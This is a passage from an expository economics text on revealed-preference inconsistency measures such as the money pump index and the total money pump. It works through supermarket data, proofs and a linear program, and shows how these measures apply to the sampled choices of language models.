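The MPI can have the same problem. Every two-purchase cycle in this example has an MPI of 30%, so the mean over these cycles is 30% for both shoppers, although Alice has five and Bob has 25. A language model that gives an odd answer one time in ten could have the same mean MPI as one that changes its answer on every other question. Anyone reporting a mean MPI should therefore also report the number of cycles.

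Another measure of inconsistency, the Houtman-Maks index, is the smallest number of observations one must delete to make the rest consistent, which is one for Alice and five for Bob. Varian's index gives each observation its own fraction e and uses the fractions closest to 1 that remove every violation. Dean and Martin's minimum cost index is the lowest total value of the revealed preferences that one must ignore to break all the cycles. Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index, from *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, uses the ranking that comes closest to the choices and counts how many better-ranked options the chooser passed over.

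The swaps index doesn't require prices, so researchers could apply it to forced choices like those of gpt-oss-20b. For the laptop buyer, the ranking A, B, C matches two of the three choices. In the other, the buyer passed over a single better option, so the index is one swap in three choices.

### Households at the supermarket

Echenique and colleagues applied the MPI to checkout records for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the purchases into four-week periods, partly to reduce the effect of stockpiling, which left 26 observations per household. They included only food, assuming that other spending affects food purchases only through the money left over.

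Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP at least once. All but one of these also violated WARP, so longer cycles added only one household to the count. Most of the violations were small. The mean MPI among these households was about 6% of spending, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213, and few households were above 10%. The median household with violations violated WARP in only two of the 325 pairs of periods.

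The violations looked even smaller when measured by the AEI, with 1 − AEI averaging 2.6% for pairs of purchases. The correlation between the two measures was 0.78 for cycles of two purchases and 0.52 for cycles of four. The lower correlation makes sense because a longer cycle has more links that affect only the MPI.

Echenique and colleagues report that the MPI was higher for poorer, older, less educated and smaller households, but only income and household size had statistically significant effects in their regressions.

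They also looked for changes in taste over the year. If people like ice cream more in summer, cycles that link summer and winter purchases should have a higher MPI than cycles within the colder months. They found no such pattern. When they compared ice cream with all other food, the average MPI was 1.5% between summer and winter and 2.2% between winter and spring. They take this as support for stable preferences, but note that grocery prices tend to fall when demand peaks, which could hide a change in taste.

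### Could errors in the prices explain the violations?

Echenique and colleagues knew the shelf price of each item, but about 14% of transactions took place at a different price, mostly because of coupons. They therefore tested whether errors in the recorded prices could have produced the violations.

Suppose that the recorded prices p are the true prices q plus normally distributed random errors ε, and that the household is consistent at the true prices. For a cycle of two purchases, the trader's profit is (p¹ − p²)·(x¹ − x²), which is the sum of a true part, (q¹ − q²)·(x¹ − x²), and an error part, (ε¹ − ε²)·(x¹ − x²). If the true part is never positive, any profit must come from the errors. Larger errors are likely to produce larger profits, so the test uses the size of the errors to determine how often they alone would produce a profit as large as the actual one. It rejects consistency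 if this would happen less than 5% of the time.

Afriat's theorem does not guarantee that the true part is never positive. It implies only that

λ¹ q¹·(x¹ − x²) ≤ λ² q²·(x¹ − x²),

where λ¹ and λ² are the weights from Afriat's inequalities. Each weight is the marginal utility of income, meaning the extra utility the household would have got from one more dollar on that occasion. If the two weights are equal, they cancel, and the true part cannot be positive. The test therefore assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the household in every period.

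Echenique and colleagues think this is reasonable for groceries, but a household can be consistent without satisfying it. Polisson and Quah give the example of someone who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) in normal times and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2) during a festival. These purchases satisfy GARP, but the inequality holds only if a dollar is worth at least twice as much in normal times as during the festival. The MPI is zero here, although a trader could profit by swapping the bundles. The total money pump in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) counts this kind of profit.

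The standard deviation of the coupon discounts was 1.11 cents per unit. With errors of that size, Echenique and colleagues could not reject consistency for any of the violations. They had to assume errors a fifth as large to reject it for about 5% of them.

If the value of a dollar varied between periods, the test could reject consistent households by mistake, but here it rejected no households. A greater concern, which Echenique and colleagues acknowledge, is that the test rejects too rarely because it treats the part of the profit not due to pricing errors as zero. That part is often negative, so the errors must offset it before any profit appears. The result shows that pricing errors could account for the violations, but it doesn't establish that they do.

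The prompt states the prices a language model faces, so unrecorded coupons can't explain its violations. Echenique and colleagues say the same test would work for errors in the choices, but the experimenter would then need an independent estimate of the size of those errors.

### Comparing with random choices

A GARP test can reveal inconsistency only if the budgets make violations possible. If everything a shopper could afford on one trip was also affordable on another, and the shopper spent the whole budget each time, no choices on those two trips can violate GARP. Researchers therefore often check how many violations random choices would produce with the same budgets, a method Stephen Bronars introduced in 1987.

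Echenique and colleagues split each household's actual spending at random among the goods and repeated this 100 times. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real ones.

Random shoppers looked far more consistent than real shoppers, probably because a random split among hundreds of brands gives each brand a small and fairly similar share of spending. A shopper who always spends a fixed share on each good maximises a utility function, and the random shoppers come close to doing that. Real households buy a few brands and switch between them.

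Echenique and colleagues conclude that random buying is a poor model of irrational behaviour, but they find it hard to suggest a better one because there are so many ways to be irrational. Smeulders (2015) describes one alternative in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, which is to build artificial datasets by sampling choices that people actually made. Researchers can also calculate the index for the artificial data to see whether a score of, say, 6% is high or low for those budgets. This comparison would be just as useful for a language model, since a low MPI means little if random answers would have scored just as low.

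### Too many cycles to check

Polisson and Quah say the AEI is popular mainly because it is easy to compute. A computer can list the cost ratios between all pairs of purchases, test GARP at the middle value, discard half of the list and repeat. In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the AEI can be computed exactly and efficiently, but that computing the Varian and Houtman-Maks indices is NP-hard. If an NP-hard problem had an efficient solution method, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

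The mean MPI is also hard to compute. With 26 observations, about 4.4 × 10²⁵ cycles are possible, so Echenique and colleagues checked only the 95,225 with up to four purchases. In a 2013 comment on their paper, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues proved that computing the exact mean or median is NP-hard.

Smeulders's thesis gives the full proof that anyone who could compute the mean MPI quickly could also quickly count the cycles in any network of points and arrows, a known hard problem. Smeulders builds a set of purchases whose revealed preferences match the arrows, then adds two purchases that form a separate cycle. He also makes a second version that differs only in the MPI of the added cycle. If that MPI is 0.10 in one version and 0.15 in the other, and the mean MPI differs by 0.005, then the difference of 0.05 is spread over ten cycles, nine of which are in the original network.

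This proof lets the number of goods grow with the number of purchases. Smeulders leaves open whether the problem is still hard when the number of goods is fixed, as in an experiment where a model always divides its budget between two goods.

Smeulders and colleagues suggest reporting the largest and smallest MPI instead, because these are easy to find. To check whether any cycle has an MPI above 10%, one can take the saving at each link, subtract 10% of the spending, and look for a cycle with a positive total. Standard algorithms do this quickly, and repeating the check with other percentages narrows down the largest MPI. Among the 396 supermarket households, the largest MPI averaged 9.4% and the smallest 3.4%. The two were equal for almost a fifth of the households.

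Kader estimates the mean by sampling. The method puts the observations in a random order and turns each run of neighbouring observations into a cycle, with the last leading back to the first. Each pair of observations that are not neighbours also becomes a cycle of two. With 26 observations, each ordering gives 625 cycles to check for GARP violations. Every pair appears in every ordering, but a longer cycle appears only if its members are next to each other in the right sequence, so Kader gives longer cycles more weight. As the number of random orderings grows, the weighted mean approaches the exact mean.

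For the supermarket households, Kader's estimates averaged 6.07%, compared with 6.10% when only cycles of up to four purchases were counted. Kader concludes that leaving out longer cycles made almost no difference. But the method used only about 1,200 orderings for a typical household, which gives any particular cycle of five purchases less than a 2% chance of appearing. Both averages therefore depend mostly on short cycles, so their similarity is weak evidence about the effect of long ones.

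Kader's estimates also match the exact mean for the 75 households whose largest and smallest MPI are equal. This is a weak test, because all the cycles in each of these households have the same MPI, so any weighted average of them would be correct. Kader acknowledges that the method would need an impractical number of orderings if violations occurred only in very long cycles, but expects this to be unusual in consumer data. Researchers who use the method on a language model would have to check whether this is also unusual in the model's choices.

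## The total money pump and its link to wasted utility

The MPI measures one cycle at a time, so a buyer with many cycles has many indices, and their mean is hard to compute. Lanier and colleagues (2024, revised July 2026) replace these indices with a single number, the total money pump (TMP), which is the most money an arbitrageur could make from the whole dataset.

In the two-good example, the consumer pays 5 for each of two bundles that would have cost 4 on the other occasion. The arbitrageur earns 2 by exchanging the bundles and nothing by leaving them in place, so the total money pump is 2.

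With more purchases there are more ways to match bundles with prices. Let σ be a reshuffle (mathematicians call it a permutation) that assigns one of the purchased bundles to each observation, using every bundle once. Then

TMP = max over σ of Σₜ pᵗ·(xᵗ − x^σ(t)).

The arbitrageur sells the consumer xᵗ and buys x^σ(t), both at the prices of observation t. The consumer receives the same bundles as before, and the arbitrageur ends with no stock. If no reshuffle makes money, the dataset satisfies *cyclical monotonicity*.

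Kader's three purchases allow six reshuffles:

| Bought at trip 1 prices | Bought at trip 2 prices | Bought at trip 3 prices | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle 1 | Bundle 2 | Bundle 3 | 0 |
| Bundle 2 | Bundle 1 | Bundle 3 | 5 |
| Bundle 1 | Bundle 3 | Bundle 2 | 3 |
| Bundle 3 | Bundle 2 | Bundle 1 | −1 |
| Bundle 3 | Bundle 1 | Bundle 2 | 0 |
| Bundle 2 | Bundle 3 | Bundle 1 | 7 |

The TMP is 7, or 20% of the 35 the shopper spent. The cycle between trips 1 and 2 has a higher MPI, 25%, but it yields only 5, and using it prevents the more profitable reshuffle.

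A reshuffle can also exploit several separate cycles at once. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, the most lucrative single cycle yields 5, but the arbitrageur can make 8 by exploiting two smaller cycles instead.

This makes the TMP sensitive to how often a buyer makes mistakes. Suppose an experimenter asks each of the two price questions in the first example five times. One buyer makes the expensive choice every time. The arbitrageur can pair the purchases into five swaps and make 10 from the 50 spent, so the TMP is 20%. Another buyer makes the expensive choice only once at each set of prices and the cheaper one otherwise. For this buyer, the TMP is 2 out of 42, or about 5%. The mean MPI over two-purchase cycles doesn't depend on the number of cycles, and is 20% for both buyers.

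### Two ways to measure waste

The TMP is the amount of money a hypothetical trader could extract from someone who makes the observed choices. Lanier and colleagues prove that it also equals the least waste those choices could involve under any utility function, and they measure waste in two ways.

The first uses quasilinear utility, which is the value of a bundle, in dollars, minus its cost. A function U *quasilinearly rationalises* the data if, in every observation, the purchased bundle gives the highest value of U(x) − pᵗ·x among all possible bundles. There is no fixed budget in this model. The chooser stops buying when another unit is worth less than its price. If the choices don't fit, the utility wasted in observation t is

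maxₓ [U(x) − pᵗ·x] − [U(xᵗ) − pᵗ·xᵗ],

the best result available minus the one achieved. We add this up over all observations and look for the function U that makes the total as small as possible. Allen and Rehbeck (2018), in *Satisficing, Aggregation, and Quasilinear Utility*, treat the quasilinear model as an approximation and interpret the error as satisficing, which means settling for something good enough. Lanier and colleagues credit the two economists with the wasted-utility measure.

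The second measure assumes that the chooser has one budget for all the periods and wants the highest sum U(x¹) + U(x²) + ... that it can buy. A function U *additively rationalises* the data if no other sequence of bundles with the same total cost gives a higher sum, and every cheaper sequence gives a lower one. When the choices don't fit U in this way, the overspending is the amount spent minus the least that would have bought the same total utility. Again, we choose the U that minimises this. As a share of total spending, the result is a version of 1 − AEI that treats the whole dataset as a single purchase.

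The theorem is that the TMP, the least wasted utility and the least overspending are always equal. The special case where all three are zero is older. Martin Browning showed in 1989 that cyclical monotonicity is equivalent to an additive rationalisation, and Donald Brown and Caterina Calsamiglia showed in 2007 that it is equivalent to a quasilinear one.

The TMP is the waste under the utility function U that minimises it, so a chooser whose real utility function is different may have wasted more. For example, a model that buys the same unsuitable laptop at every set of prices has a TMP of zero, because reshuffling identical laptops saves no money.

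The theorem also covers goods that come only in whole units. The argument for GARP relies on a shopper being able to buy a slightly larger bundle, but cyclical monotonicity doesn't, because leftover money already has a value in the model. The three coffee purchases have a TMP of 3 out of 6 even if coffee is sold only in whole bags.

### Why the amounts are equal

One direction of the proof takes three steps. Pick any utility function U and any reshuffle σ.

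1. In observation t, the chooser could have bought x^σ(t). The best result available was therefore at least U(x^σ(t)) − pᵗ·x^σ(t).
2. The waste in observation t is therefore at least [U(x^σ(t)) − pᵗ·x^σ(t)] − [U(xᵗ) − pᵗ·xᵗ].
3. Now add up over all observations. The reshuffle uses every bundle once, so the terms U(x^σ(t)) and U(xᵗ) have the same sum and cancel. What remains is Σₜ pᵗ·(xᵗ − x^σ(t)), the arbitrageur's profit.

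So the waste is at least the profit for any utility function and any reshuffle. The same bound holds for overspending. The reshuffled purchases contain the same bundles and so give the same total utility, so the cheapest way to reach that total can't cost more than they do.

The harder direction requires a utility function for which the waste is no larger than the TMP. Lanier and colleagues find it by looking at the arbitrageur's purchases instead of the consumer's. If the arbitrageur has used the most profitable reshuffle, no second trader could make money by reshuffling the arbitrageur's purchases, because the two reshuffles together would be a single reshuffle of the original data with a profit above the maximum. The arbitrageur's purchases therefore satisfy cyclical monotonicity, and by the older theorem some U quasilinearly rationalises them. Under this U, the best bundle at each set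 of prices is the one the arbitrageur bought, so the consumer's waste equals the sum in step 3 with the most profitable σ, which is the TMP.

In the two-good example, the arbitrageur buys (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1). Afriat's inequalities gave a function for these exchanged purchases, the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, which values both bundles at 4. The arbitrageur pays 4 each time and breaks even, which is the best possible result under this function. The consumer pays 5 each time for a bundle worth 4, wasting 1 on each purchase.

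### A linear program for the TMP

Trying every reshuffle is hopeless for large datasets, since 26 purchases have about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Fortunately, the least wasted utility is the solution of a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The program looks for a number uₜ for each observation and a slack εₜ of at least zero that minimise Σₜ εₜ, subject to

uₛ ≤ uₜ + pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) + εₜ for every pair of observations s and t.

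These are Afriat's inequalities with every weight λᵗ set to 1, because a dollar has the same value in every observation. The added slack εₜ is the amount by which the chooser can fall short of the best bundle.

For Kader's dataset, the inequalities reduce to lower limits on the slacks:

- ε₁ must be at least u₂ − u₁ + 3 and at least u₃ − u₁ − 4.
- ε₂ must be at least u₁ − u₂ + 2 and at least u₃ − u₂ + 1.
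- ε₃ must be at least u₁ − u₃ + 3 and at least u₂ − u₃ + 2.

With u = (0, 0, 1), the smallest slacks that work are (3, 2, 2), which add up to 7. No other choice gives a smaller total, because adding the first limit on ε₁, the second on ε₂ and the first on ε₃ cancels the u's and leaves ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ ≥ 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. The numbers 3, 1 and 3 are the savings in the arbitrageur's best reshuffle.

The total is always 7, but its division among the trips depends on the choice of u. With u = (0, 0, 3), the slacks are (3, 4, 0), and the shopper made no mistake on trip 3. With u = (0, −3, 1), they are (0, 5, 2), and the shopper made no mistake on trip 1. Using the slacks to find a model's bad answers therefore means picking one of many equally good explanations.

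The same program can also limit how much the shopper values a good, even though the shopper's choices are inconsistent. Bundle 3 is bundle 1 plus one more unit of the third good. In every solution with a total slack of 7, u₃ exceeds u₁ by 1 to 3 dollars, which is the value of the extra unit to the shopper. These limits come from the arbitrageur's purchases, which include bundle 3 at trip 2 prices, where the third good costs 1 dollar, and bundle 1 at trip 3 prices, where it costs 3 dollars.

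This estimate assumes that the shopper's true utility function is one of those that minimise the waste. That assumption is strong, and it noticeably affects the result here. Trips 1 and 3 are consistent with each other, and alone they would put the value of the extra unit between 3 and 4 dollars, because the shopper bought bundle 3 when the unit cost 3 dollars and bundle 1 when it cost 4.

Allen and Rehbeck's satisficing interpretation also limits what we can predict. *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model* (2020) explains that when we estimate how much more someone values one bundle than another, the only source of error is that the observed choices may not have been optimal. Predicting how a price change would affect their welfare adds a second source, because we don't know which of the good-enough bundles they would choose at the new prices.

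### What the TMP demands beyond GARP

Suppose someone buys one unit of a good when the price is 1 and two units when the price is 2, spending 1 and then 4. On the first occasion two units would have cost 2, more than they spent, so the purchases reveal no preference for one unit over two. GARP holds, and any increasing utility function rationalises the data.

If the person had bought two units at the low price and one at the high price, they would have spent 2 each time, or 4 instead of 5. The TMP is therefore 1, or 20% of their spending. No quasilinear utility function fits these choices, because buying only one unit at the low price implies that a second unit is worth at most 1, while buying two at the high price implies that it is worth at least 2.

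Like Polisson and Quah's festival shopper, this person may have done nothing wrong. The arbitrageur loses 1 on the first trade by buying an extra unit and makes 2 on the second by selling it, just as a merchant stores goods to sell later.

An earlier version of the paper defines a constrained TMP, in which the arbitrageur may not lose money on any trade. It is zero exactly when GARP holds, so it's zero here. It suits a researcher who wants to add up the cost of GARP violations without assuming that a dollar always has the same value. The unconstrained TMP tests both that assumption and the consistency of the choices, so a positive score doesn't show which has failed.

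### When a dollar is always worth the same

Economists often assume quasilinear utility because it makes problems tractable. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Assessing Misspecification and Aggregation for Structured Preferences*, tested it on supermarket scanner data and found that every individual's choices were inconsistent with it. But they couldn't reject the hypothesis that a single shopper representing the whole group has quasilinear utility. Slides for a talk on the same work list mechanism design, models of choice between products, and tests of rational expectations among the areas that use the assumption.

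Averaging has this effect because, at least when everyone faces the same prices, the profit from any reshuffle of the average bundles is the average of the profits it would make from each individual. The best reshuffle for one shopper is usually not the best for another, so no single reshuffle can exploit all of them fully. A low TMP for the pooled answers of several language models would therefore be weak evidence about any one of them. And if every human shopper fails the test, the size of a model's TMP is more interesting than whether it is exactly zero.

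The assumption is most plausible when purchases are small compared with the buyer's wealth and close together in time. Suppose a user lets a model spend up to $500 a month on household supplies and keeps whatever is left. A dollar saved in March is worth about as much to this user as a dollar saved in April, so the TMP measures how much less the user could have paid for the same goods over the whole period. It would still be unfair to blame the model for buying printer ink in March, when the user needed it, just because ink was cheaper in April.

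The assumption is much less plausible in a budget allocation task that tells a model to divide a fixed income between two goods. Money left over has no stated use, so the value of a dollar depends on the size of the income. Suppose a model always spends half its income on each good. With an income of 2 at prices (1, 1) and an income of 8 at prices (2, 2), it buys the same bundles as the festival shopper. The rule is consistent, but the TMP is 2 out of 10.

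If the income m is the same in every question, the problem disappears for this model. Its choices maximise the quasilinear utility

(m/2)(ln a + ln b) − p·x,

because the marginal value of each good equals its price when the model spends m/2 on it. The TMP is then zero whatever the prices. In fact, this works for any consistent chooser whose proportions depend on relative prices but not on income. Others, such as a chooser that switches to better brands as its income goes further, can still have a positive TMP. An experimenter who wants to use the TMP should therefore keep the income constant, or at least report a GARP-based measure beside it.

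### Profits over the long run

To find the best reshuffle, the arbitrageur has to know every price and every purchase in advance. A real trader might know only how often each set of prices occurs and how often the consumer buys each bundle. Lanier and colleagues show that knowing only these frequencies makes little difference over a long enough period.

Their long-run version replaces the list of observations with a probability distribution over prices and bundles. The arbitrageur chooses a rule that specifies which bundle to buy at each set of prices, or the probabilities of buying different bundles. The rule must leave the overall frequency of each bundle unchanged, so that purchases match sales on average. The long-run TMP is the highest expected profit per period that any such rule can earn. As the number of observations T grows, TMP/T approaches this number with probability one. The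 result assumes that prices and purchases have finite variance and follow a stationary and ergodic process, which roughly means that their pattern doesn't change over time and that long-run frequencies converge.

Suppose the consumer in the two-good example faces prices (1, 2) or (2, 1) depending on a fair coin, and always buys the expensive bundle. An arbitrageur who always buys the cheaper bundle makes 1 in every period. Over 100 periods with 53 heads and 47 tails, the most profitable exact reshuffle makes 47 swaps and earns 94. The arbitrageur following the rule earns 100, but ends with six more of one bundle than they started with and owes six of the other. Over more periods, this imbalance becomes negligible relative to the number of trades, and the profit from the exact reshuffle also approaches 1 per period.

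The long-run TMP also equals the long-run wasted utility and the long-run overspending. The proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Here the problem is to assign bundles to sets of prices as cheaply as possible.

Someone testing a language model could use this convergence to check whether a result depends on the number of questions. If they draw the prices from a fixed distribution and the model answers each question separately, the TMP per question should approach a fixed value as the number of questions grows.

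### Recovering utility when the buyer misperceives prices

A buyer with a stable utility function can still waste money because it misperceives prices. Lanier and colleagues model a buyer who maximises U₀(x) − p̃·x, where p̃ is the price it perceives. The researcher sees only the true prices p and the purchases. If the perceived prices have the same overall distribution as the true ones, the true function U₀ is among those that minimise the wasted utility.

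Each purchase is optimal at the prices the buyer perceived. Perceived and true prices occur with the same frequencies, so the arbitrageur can reshuffle the true prices to match each bundle with its perceived prices. This matching satisfies cyclical monotonicity, so no other reshuffle earns the arbitrageur more. The buyer's waste under U₀ therefore equals the long-run TMP. Both equal the average of (p − p̃)·x, the difference between what the buyer paid and what the bundle would have cost at the perceived prices.

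With enough data and enough variation in it, the linear program recovers U₀ itself, up to a constant, as well as the amount wasted. If the buyer chooses from a finite list of products, for example, it is enough for prices to range over a connected region. A handful of round prices would leave a range of possible values for each product.

Lanier and colleagues give several examples of misperception that meet the condition. In one, the buyer acts on prices that are k periods old. Suppose each period's prices are a weighted average of the previous period's prices and a long-run mean, plus a random shock, with weight α on the previous prices. The expected waste per period is then

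(1 − αᵏ)S₀,

where S₀ is the difference in spending between a buyer who ignores prices altogether and one who gets the same mix of bundles as cheaply as possible. With α = 0.9, prices one period old waste 10% of S₀ and prices ten periods old waste about 65%. If α = 0, old prices contain no information about current ones, and the buyer wastes all of S₀.

In another example, the buyer fails to update its prices with probability β in each period. The waste is then β(1 − α)/(1 − αβ) times S₀, or about 9% of S₀ when α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. A third buyer sees an old price and guesses the current one by drawing at random from the prices likely to follow. This wastes at least as much as using the old price, because the guess adds noise.

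A language model might make the first kind of mistake in a long conversation by using a price from an earlier message. Experimenters usually draw prices independently for each question, which corresponds to α = 0, so even a one-question delay would be as bad as ignoring prices.

The condition on the distribution rules out any consistent bias. Suppose a model underestimates every price by 10%, perhaps because prices have risen since its training. It maximises U₀(x) − 0.9p·x, which gives the same choices as maximising U₀(x)/0.9 − p·x. Its TMP is zero, so the test detects no waste, and the recovered utility function overstates the value of everything by about 11%.

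Recovery also depends on the stable-utility assumption, because the method treats every inconsistency as a mistake about prices. Lanier and colleagues suggest thinking of the best reshuffle as correcting the consumer's behaviour. For the shopper who bought mostly soup in January and mostly ice cream in July, the correction would swap the two months' purchases and save 2 dollars.

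## When choices are random: draws and choice probabilities

The examples so far have treated each purchase as fixed, but a language model that samples its answers may buy a laptop the first time it is asked and decline the second time it is asked the same question. For the same model, the total money pump can be zero if an experimenter records the choice probabilities and large if the experimenter records the individual draws.

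### Random utility

People also answer the same question differently on different occasions, and psychologists had a model of this long before language models existed. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that each of two things a person compares makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. *Discrete Choice Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) traces the usual formula for random utility to these psychological experiments:

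Uᵢ = uᵢ + εᵢ,

where uᵢ is the fixed part of the utility of option i, and εᵢ is a random part. The chooser picks the option with the highest total.

In 1959, Duncan Luce instead put a condition on the probabilities themselves. The odds of choosing A rather than B should be the same whatever other options are available. In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden turned the logit model, which fits both descriptions, into a standard tool for predicting choices such as how people travel to work. The model assumes that the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

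### Softmax sampling as a logit model

Buchanan and Foster prove that a language model's choice of a single token is exactly a logit model. The token's raw score is the fixed part of its utility, and the temperature τ multiplies the noise:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ.

For a standard Gumbel distribution, the chance that ε is below z is exp(−e^(−z)). The proof calculates how often token i has the highest total:

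1. Suppose εᵢ equals z. Token i then beats token j if εⱼ is less than z + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ, which has probability exp(−e^(−z) · e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)).
2. The noise terms are independent, so the chance that i beats every other token is the product of these probabilities.
3. The density of εᵢ at z is e^(−z) · exp(−e^(−z)). Its second factor is what step 1 would give for j = i, so multiplying the density by the product gives e^(−z) · exp(−K e^(−z)), where K is the sum of e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ) over the whole vocabulary.
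4. Adding up over all values of z, with the substitution t = e^(−z), gives the integral of e^(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K.

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ), the softmax formula. Drawing from the softmax probabilities produces each choice as often as adding Gumbel noise would, so the software doesn't have to add the noise. It must draw from the whole vocabulary, so Buchanan and Foster switch off top-p sampling, a common setting that discards the least likely tokens before the draw.

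Economists who study people have to assume a distribution for the noise, but Buchanan and Foster know exactly how the sampling noise is distributed.

The scores that serve as utilities aren't in dollars, however. Buchanan and Foster assume that each score is a constant κ times the option's utility, plus an amount that is the same for every option in the prompt. In their portfolio task, an improvement worth one percentage point of return raised the score by about 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. If two portfolios differed only by that improvement, then at temperature 1 Gemma would choose the better one about 81% of the time and Llama about 51%. The same temperature can therefore produce very different amounts of noise in money terms. An experimenter who sees only sampled choices can estimate κ/τ, but needs to know the temperature τ to find κ.

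### From one prompt to many

The proof applies to each prompt separately. If each answer's score is τ times the logarithm of its probability, the softmax formula returns exactly those probabilities, whatever positive values they have. A model could therefore buy an item 38% of the time when it costs 50 cents and 62% of the time when it costs $1.50, and its choices at each price would still fit random utility exactly.

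Game theorists have met a similar problem with quantal response models, in which players favour better moves but sometimes make mistakes. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) cites a 2008 result by Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok that, without strong assumptions about the noise, such a model can explain any outcome of a single game. To test the model, the paper assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every game. A language model's sampling noise at a fixed temperature does have the same distribution in every prompt, but its utilities may differ between prompts, so a similar test has to assume that they are stable.

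The result also changes when the model reasons before it answers. The reasoning becomes part of the prompt for the final token, so if the model samples its reasoning, the scores that determine its choice are random too. Suppose a model is choosing between portfolios A and B, and a single token decides whether it writes about returns, which it does 60% of the time, or about risk. It picks A 60% of the time after writing about returns and 1% of the time after writing about risk, so it picks A about 36% of the time overall. At temperature zero, it always writes about returns and then always picks A. Lowering the temperature therefore changes the favourite from B to A, whereas in the logit model it only makes the favourite more likely.

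Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. Estimated risk aversion fell by more than 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B. All four also became more decisive, as measured by κ. The exact result therefore applies only to a model's preference before it reasons, which Buchanan and Foster call its default preference.

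### Three readings of stable utility

Suppose a model chooses A over B in 60 of 100 draws from the same prompt. What this means depends on how we read the stable-utility assumption:

| Reading | What the 60–40 split means | What stays the same across observations |
|---|---|---|
| Every draw maximises one function | A and B are tied | The function |
| One function plus independent noise | A has the higher utility, by 0.41 times the noise scale if the noise is logit | The function and the distribution of the noise |
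| A distribution over functions | A beats B according to 60% of the functions | The distribution |

Afriat's theorem, applied to individual draws, uses the strictest of these readings. If A and B aren't tied, even one reversal in a thousand draws contradicts it. Buchanan and Foster allow for noise by counting a model as preferring A if it is more likely to choose A than B, so 60–40 and 99–1 splits are equally good evidence of the ranking.

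Noise around one utility function is a special case of a distribution over functions, because adding a random amount to each option's utility produces another utility function. Researchers can still distinguish independent noise from a model that switches between two or three functions, because the noise can produce every possible ranking of the options, while switching can produce only two or three rankings.

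### A model that buys half the time

Suppose a model can buy one item per period, at a price of $0.50 or $1.50 with equal probability. The item is worth $1 plus a random amount ε, and the model buys if the total is greater than the price. The random amount ε has a logistic distribution with scale 1, which is the distribution of the difference between two independent Gumbel terms. The probability of buying at price p is then 1/(1 + exp(p − 1)), or 0.622 at the low price and 0.378 at the high price.

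Lanier and colleagues define the total money pump (TMP) so that a "bundle" can be a list of probabilities. If we treat these two probabilities as the data, the arbitrageur can only swap them or leave them in place. Swapping them means buying 0.378 of an item at $0.50 and 0.622 at $1.50, which costs about 24 cents more than the model paid. The arbitrageur does better by leaving them in place, so the TMP is zero.

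Now suppose we record the purchases themselves. In 1,000 periods, with 500 at each price, we can expect the following:

| Price | Times the model buys | Times it declines |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 311 | 189 |
| $1.50 | 189 | 311 |

The arbitrageur buys an item on each of the 189 occasions when the model declined the low price, and sells them to the model on the 189 occasions when it paid the high price. The profit is one dollar per item, which comes to $189, or about $0.19 per period. The model spent about $439, so the TMP is 43% of its spending.

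The arbitrageur makes money by matching particular refusals with particular purchases, and choice probabilities don't record individual refusals or purchases. Averaging hid the inconsistencies of Allen and Rehbeck's supermarket shoppers in the same way. A TMP for a language model therefore means little unless the experimenter says whether it describes individual draws or choice probabilities.

### Why the probabilities satisfy cyclical monotonicity

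The zero in this example is no accident. Additive random utility always produces probabilities that satisfy cyclical monotonicity, provided that the noise doesn't depend on the prices and a dollar always has the same value. The reason is the shape of what McFadden called the *surplus function*, the average utility of the best option:

W(u) = E[maxᵢ (uᵢ + εᵢ)].

This function is convex, meaning it never curves downwards. For any values of the noise, the utility of the best option is the highest of several straight lines, so it is convex. *Estimating Semi-parametric Panel Multinomial Choice Models using Cyclic Monotonicity* (2016) notes in a short proof that averaging over the noise preserves convexity.

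The slope of W with respect to uᵢ is the probability of choosing option i. If uᵢ rises by a penny, the best available utility rises by a penny when option i is already the best and otherwise stays the same, so on average it rises by a penny times the probability of choosing i. Economists call this the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem.

A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent lines. Let xᵗ be the list of choice probabilities at prices pᵗ, and write Wᵗ for the surplus at those prices. Moving to the prices of another observation s changes the utilities by pᵗ − pˢ, so

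Wˢ ≥ Wᵗ + xᵗ·(pᵗ − pˢ).

If we add up these inequalities for any reshuffle that assigns each xᵗ to the prices of some observation s, the surpluses cancel because each appears once on both sides. The total cost of the probabilities at their own prices is therefore no higher than their total cost after the reshuffle, so the arbitrageur can't make a profit.

In the buy-or-not example, the surplus is ln(1 + e^(1 − p)), which is about 0.974 at the low price and 0.474 at the high price. Raising the price by a dollar thus lowers the surplus by 0.50. This drop must lie between the two probabilities of buying, 0.378 and 0.622, because the surplus falls more slowly as the price rises. Melo and colleagues note that with only two options, cyclical monotonicity reduces to ordinary monotonicity, which here means that the probability of buying must not rise with the price.

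The argument doesn't depend on logistic noise. In *Random Projection Estimation of Discrete-Choice Models with Large Choice Sets*, Chiong and Shum (2016) allow the noise to have any distribution and to be correlated across options. They require the noise to be independent of the options' observed features, such as their prices.

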